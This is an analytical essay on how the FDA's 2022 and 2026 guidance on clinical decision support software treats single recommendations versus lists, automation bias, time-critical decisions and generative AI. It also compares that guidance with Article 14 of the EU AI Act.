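The FDA changed its approach to single answers between its 2019 draft guidance and its final guidance of September 2022. The draft sorted software partly by how serious the patient's condition was. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* notes that the agency had planned not to enforce device rules for some software that informed care in non-serious situations. The final guidance didn't mention that plan. According to DLA Piper's *Your clinical decision support software may now be regulated by FDA* (2022), the final guidance replaced the risk levels with new concepts such as automation bias.

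Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) summarises how the agency then read the third criterion. To meet it, software had to offer information and options without giving a specific treatment output or directive, supporting time-critical decisions, or replacing or directing the professional's judgement. A program that listed suitable antibiotics could therefore be exempt, but one that named a single antibiotic was a device.

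The FDA reasoned that a single output might make automation bias more likely than "a list of options or complete information" would. It argued that a doctor who sees one answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* reproduces the passage, which makes a similar argument about urgent decisions. National Law Review pointed out that even a list could fail if the decision was time-critical.

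This hypothesis is plausible, but the agency had little evidence for it. The law firm Cooley complains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004. That paper's title is about time-critical systems, so it seems a better source for the point about urgency than the one about lists. The most direct medical test, the sepsis trial, came four years after the guidance, and its results did not favour the list.

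### Did the rule force developers to invent choices?

Critics objected that sometimes only one option is sensible. The law firm Covington writes that the 2022 reading seemed to require a list for every scenario, even when only one option was clinically appropriate. If the woman with cystitis had allergies and kidney disease that ruled out every antibiotic but one, a program that named only that drug would have been a device. To be exempt, it apparently would have had to show her doctor another option as well.

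In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, the law firm Sidley argues that adding unlikely options could do more harm than good when one outcome is by far the most probable. A calculation with made-up numbers shows when this would be true. Say the software's first choice is right for 95 patients in 100, and a second option tempts 3% of doctors away from it when it is right:

patients harmed = 95 × 0.03 = 2.85

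The second option would have to rescue at least 2.85 of the other five patients, or 57%, to make up for this. A real alternative might do so if it is usually the right treatment when the first choice is wrong, but an option the developer added only to make a list almost certainly wouldn't.

Critics also had a legal objection. Covington reports that the FDA seemed to rely heavily on the plural word "recommendations" in the Act, and that many people thought this went beyond what Congress intended. The plural is a weak basis for the rule because, under the Dictionary Act, a general US statute, courts read plural words as including the singular unless the context indicates otherwise. Sidley adds that Congress can't have meant automation bias to disqualify software, because all CDS involves automation. This argument is less convincing, since Congress did exclude software that doctors are meant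 to rely on primarily, which is close to a rule against automation bias. However, that exclusion is in the fourth criterion, which is about reasons, not in the third.

The 2022 rule did discourage developers from hiding acceptable alternatives. An inspector could also check the format by looking at the screen, whereas finding out whether a program makes doctors rely on it too much takes an experiment.

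### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The FDA still reads the third criterion in basically the same way. A prioritized list of treatments meets it, and the FDA gives the example of a program that ranks options for atrial fibrillation, an abnormal heart rhythm. A specific treatment output or directive does not meet it. The FDA has added an exception for software that meets the other criteria but gives one recommendation because "only one option is clinically appropriate". For such software, the FDA says it will exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements.

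Such a program remains a device in law. Cooley writes in its summary that it can count as non-device CDS, but the guidance doesn't classify it that way. The difference matters because the agency can withdraw its discretion if it sees a need, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They also wonder why the agency didn't broaden its reading of the third criterion instead, since the result for developers would have been the same.

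For the woman with cystitis, assuming that the software meets the first two criteria, the two versions work out roughly like this:

| What the doctor sees | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered list with adequate reasons | Not a device | Not a device |
| Ranked list without them | Device | Device |
| One drug with adequate reasons, when no other is suitable | Device | Device, but no enforcement intended |
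| One drug with adequate reasons, when several are suitable | Device | Device, if "only one option" means what it says |

### The antibiotic and back-pain examples

The last row is uncertain because of the FDA's examples. In one, software uses the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics to recommend a specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for this software. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would fail the first criterion and the FDA would regulate it.

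The example doesn't explain why only one antibiotic would be appropriate. The European guideline lists four first-line drugs for the woman with cystitis, and her symptoms, hospital stays and past antibiotics would often leave more than one of them appropriate. The facts most likely to narrow the choice to a single drug, such as allergies, pregnancy and kidney function, aren't among the example's listed inputs.

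FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a town hall on 11 March, doesn't clear this up. The presenter said that the antibiotic program qualifies "assuming" that it meets the other criteria and "has one clinically appropriate output". The guidance's phrase, "only one option is clinically appropriate", refers to the patient's treatments, but the presenter's could mean just that it is reasonable for the software to give one answer. A developer could say that about almost any single recommendation.

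A similar problem arises with software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into one recommended pathway, such as conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon, based on their history, how long they have had symptoms, and the clinical findings. The FDA again intends to leave it alone. For a patient with mild pain and no worrying findings, conservative management may well be the only appropriate pathway. But if a patient has tried exercise and painkillers for a year and is unsure about surgery, both pathways could be defensible. The choice then depends partly on how she feels about an operation, but a program that always picks one pathway would present it as only a matter of classifying her condition.

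Software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury stays under FDA oversight. The town hall presenter said it fails the fourth criterion because the patient may need immediate treatment.

Another example comes closer to defining "clinically appropriate". A program for diagnosis may show several possibilities, or only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". That would suit a program that uses conformal prediction, whose list shrinks to a single diagnosis when the model's uncertainty is low. But the FDA doesn't say how improbable the alternatives must be, and the idea doesn't apply as well to treatment, because a second drug can work slightly less well than the first and still be appropriate.

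### Time pressure and automation bias

In 2022, automation bias was part of the FDA's reason for treating software that gives a single answer as a device. The 2026 guidance discusses it under the fourth criterion. It defines automation bias much as before and still says that urgency makes it worse, because users have too little time to consider other information. It drops the claim that a single output is riskier than a list. The FDA moved and shortened the discussion of automation bias, although Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) says that the agency removed it altogether.

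The FDA therefore kept the rule about specific outputs but dropped the behavioural argument for it. It now justifies the rule only by the wording of the Act, arguing that software which gives a specific directive isn't "supporting or providing recommendations".

The 6 January version still mentioned time-critical decisions in its discussion of the third criterion, but the agency deleted the reference in the 29 January reissue. The change has little practical effect because software for time-critical decisions still fails the fourth criterion. In several of its examples, the agency says that such software fails "Criterion 3 or 4".

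It remains unclear how urgent a decision must be before the FDA regulates the software as a device. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble can benefit from enforcement discretion, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours can't. At the town hall, the FDA said that a doctor would not have enough time to consider the basis of the 24-hour prediction, though some software that predicts harm within 24 hours could still qualify. It also said that use in acute or intensive care doesn't by itself make software a device, and that some alerts may be exempt if doctors have time to review the reasons.

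The software in the sepsis trial advised physicians on the next four hours of treatment, so it would probably fail the fourth criterion in all three formats. The FDA's rule would then give the software's developer no reason to prefer a list.

The agency's examples of time-critical software concern urgent illnesses. They don't cover a doctor whose patients aren't urgently ill but who has 30 of them to see before lunch. She may be no more likely to read the reasons for a recommendation than a colleague in an emergency department.

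### Reasons carry more weight than the list

A developer who shows one answer under the new policy must still meet the fourth criterion, so the single answer needs a rationale that doctors can review. A ranked list needs one too. Two of the FDA's examples show how much this matters:

| | Cancer drugs | Depression treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Prioritized list | Prioritized list |
| Source of the ranking | Outcomes in a database of clinical studies | Outcomes in a database of clinical studies |
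| Full study reports available to the doctor | Yes | No |
| Studies that best match the patient identified | Yes | No |
| Warnings and contraindications shown | Yes | No |
| Result | Can be non-device CDS | Device |

The agency also recommends that developers describe the patients in the underlying data, the results of validation studies, and any missing information about the current patient. Watson for Oncology, with its colour-coded tiers, would probably have met the third criterion. It would have been less likely to meet the fourth, because doctors couldn't see why it ranked one regimen above another.

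Under wording added in 2026, developers should avoid overloading users with information by putting the facts most relevant to the decision first and making the rest available. Gonzalez and Newberger consider the 2022 disclosure requirements almost impossible to meet and welcome the change, particularly for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. Doctors are also more likely to read a short summary, but it can omit a fact that would have made them doubt the recommendation.

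The larger weakness is that doctors may not use the reasons they are given to reject bad advice, as many of the experiments on explanations found. In its guidance, the FDA says that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the fourth criterion. At the town hall, the agency said it had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would show this. Developers could plant errors in the advice and count how many doctors notice them, but the FDA doesn't ask for that.

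The FDA was similarly general about language models, saying that software that uses one may meet the fourth criterion if it "can sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. But a doctor can't tell from a citation supporting the chosen drug whether something else, such as an advertisement, also influenced the model's choice.

The third criterion is also awkward to apply to a chat assistant, because the format of its answer depends on what the doctor types. Covington notes that the guidance does not address medical chatbots for clinicians.

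### Padding a list or declaring one option

A developer who wants to name one drug without FDA review has at least three ways to try.

The crudest way around the rule is to pad the list. The guidance sets no minimum for how good the second option must be, so a program could show nitrofurantoin in large type, followed by a drug that hardly any doctor would choose, and call the result a prioritized list. The FDA could object that the display is meant to direct the doctor's judgement. An honest rationale for the second drug would also show that it isn't a serious option. But both safeguards work only if somebody checks the display, and software that its developer considers exempt goes on sale without FDA review.

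A program can make the main decision itself and still offer a list. For example, the FDA counts a program's output as a prioritized list if the program works out which class of over-the-counter allergy drug is likely to work best and then shows the drugs in that class. By the same logic, a program could choose an anti-inflammatory painkiller over an opioid for a patient and then list four anti-inflammatories. Lists like this were more persuasive than a single alternative in the 2025 prescribing experiment, so they don't make the advice less directive.

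Finally, the developer can declare that only one option is clinically appropriate. Covington and Arnold & Porter both note that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate". The developer has to apply the term first and has a commercial interest in the answer. It could also define the intended patients so narrowly that a single treatment fits nearly all of them. That might be good design if the software reliably recognises the patients who don't fit.

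The FDA invites developers who are unsure whether their product is a device to email the agency, request a formal determination, or discuss the criteria before they submit anything. A company that suspects the FDA will call its product a device has less reason to ask.

Only the first two routes were available under the 2022 rule. The third lets developers drop the fake alternatives, which is an improvement for patients who have one good option. But an inspector can no longer learn much from a screen that shows one drug, because deciding whether the exception applies requires knowing what else would have been suitable for that patient.

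Defenders and critics of the revision disagree mainly about how much that drawback matters. Covington calls the new policy a meaningful clarification that makes it easier for developers to follow clinical best practice. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since software that gives doctors risk scores or likely diagnoses could be harmful if nobody has validated it properly. Arnold & Porter says the revision could face a legal challenge, because the agency normally has to seek comments before making changes this large.

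### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the discussion paper contains 26 questions, proposes no policy change and is not guidance. It covers devices, so it doesn't replace the four criteria, but it suggests a different way to think about output.

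The paper would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence ranges from "non-directive" information through "action-directing" information to supervised and then fully autonomous action. These criteria are closer to what matters than the number of options. An unranked list of antibiotics looks non-directive, "prescribe nitrofurantoin" looks action-directing, and a tiered list with one preferred drug falls somewhere between them.

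The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects that the line between the two kinds of information isn't obvious. The FDA's paper says that adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an output less directive. The Chamber agrees, but wants clear criteria and worked examples. It also warns that if a small change in how a company describes its product brings much heavier requirements, companies will design products to avoid those requirements rather than to reduce risk. Padding a list of options would be an example. The Chamber represents businesses that make such products, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but the problem it describes is real.

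The Chamber wants the harm axis to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper suggests stricter controls for software aimed at patients, who are less able than clinicians to recognise errors. Both positions assume that clinicians catch many mistakes. The trials of automation bias suggest that how many they catch depends heavily on the task and on how obvious the mistake is.

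Groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their argument is in tension with the exemption for CDS, which relies on the doctor's ability to evaluate each recommendation. If a doctor can't judge how well a model performs, showing her its reasons may not be enough. The FDA received more than 500 comments in all, offering widely varied advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

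### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law addresses automation bias but doesn't prescribe an output format. Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on the output, particularly when the system gives recommendations.

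Whether a program shows one drug or ten doesn't determine whether it complies with Article 14. This avoids rewarding developers for padding the list, but it gives them less guidance. Making doctors "aware" of automation bias is a modest aim, since warnings didn't protect the medical students from it.

The Article applies to AI software that is a medical device and needs an assessment by an outside body. European device rules generally require that assessment for software that informs treatment decisions, whether it gives one option or several. Under the Act as adopted, the Article's duties begin for medical devices on 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year, to August 2028, so either way they don't yet apply. Once they do, a company could sell software that gives a ranked list of antibiotics with good reasons in the United States without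 FDA review, but would generally need an outside assessment to sell the same software in Europe.
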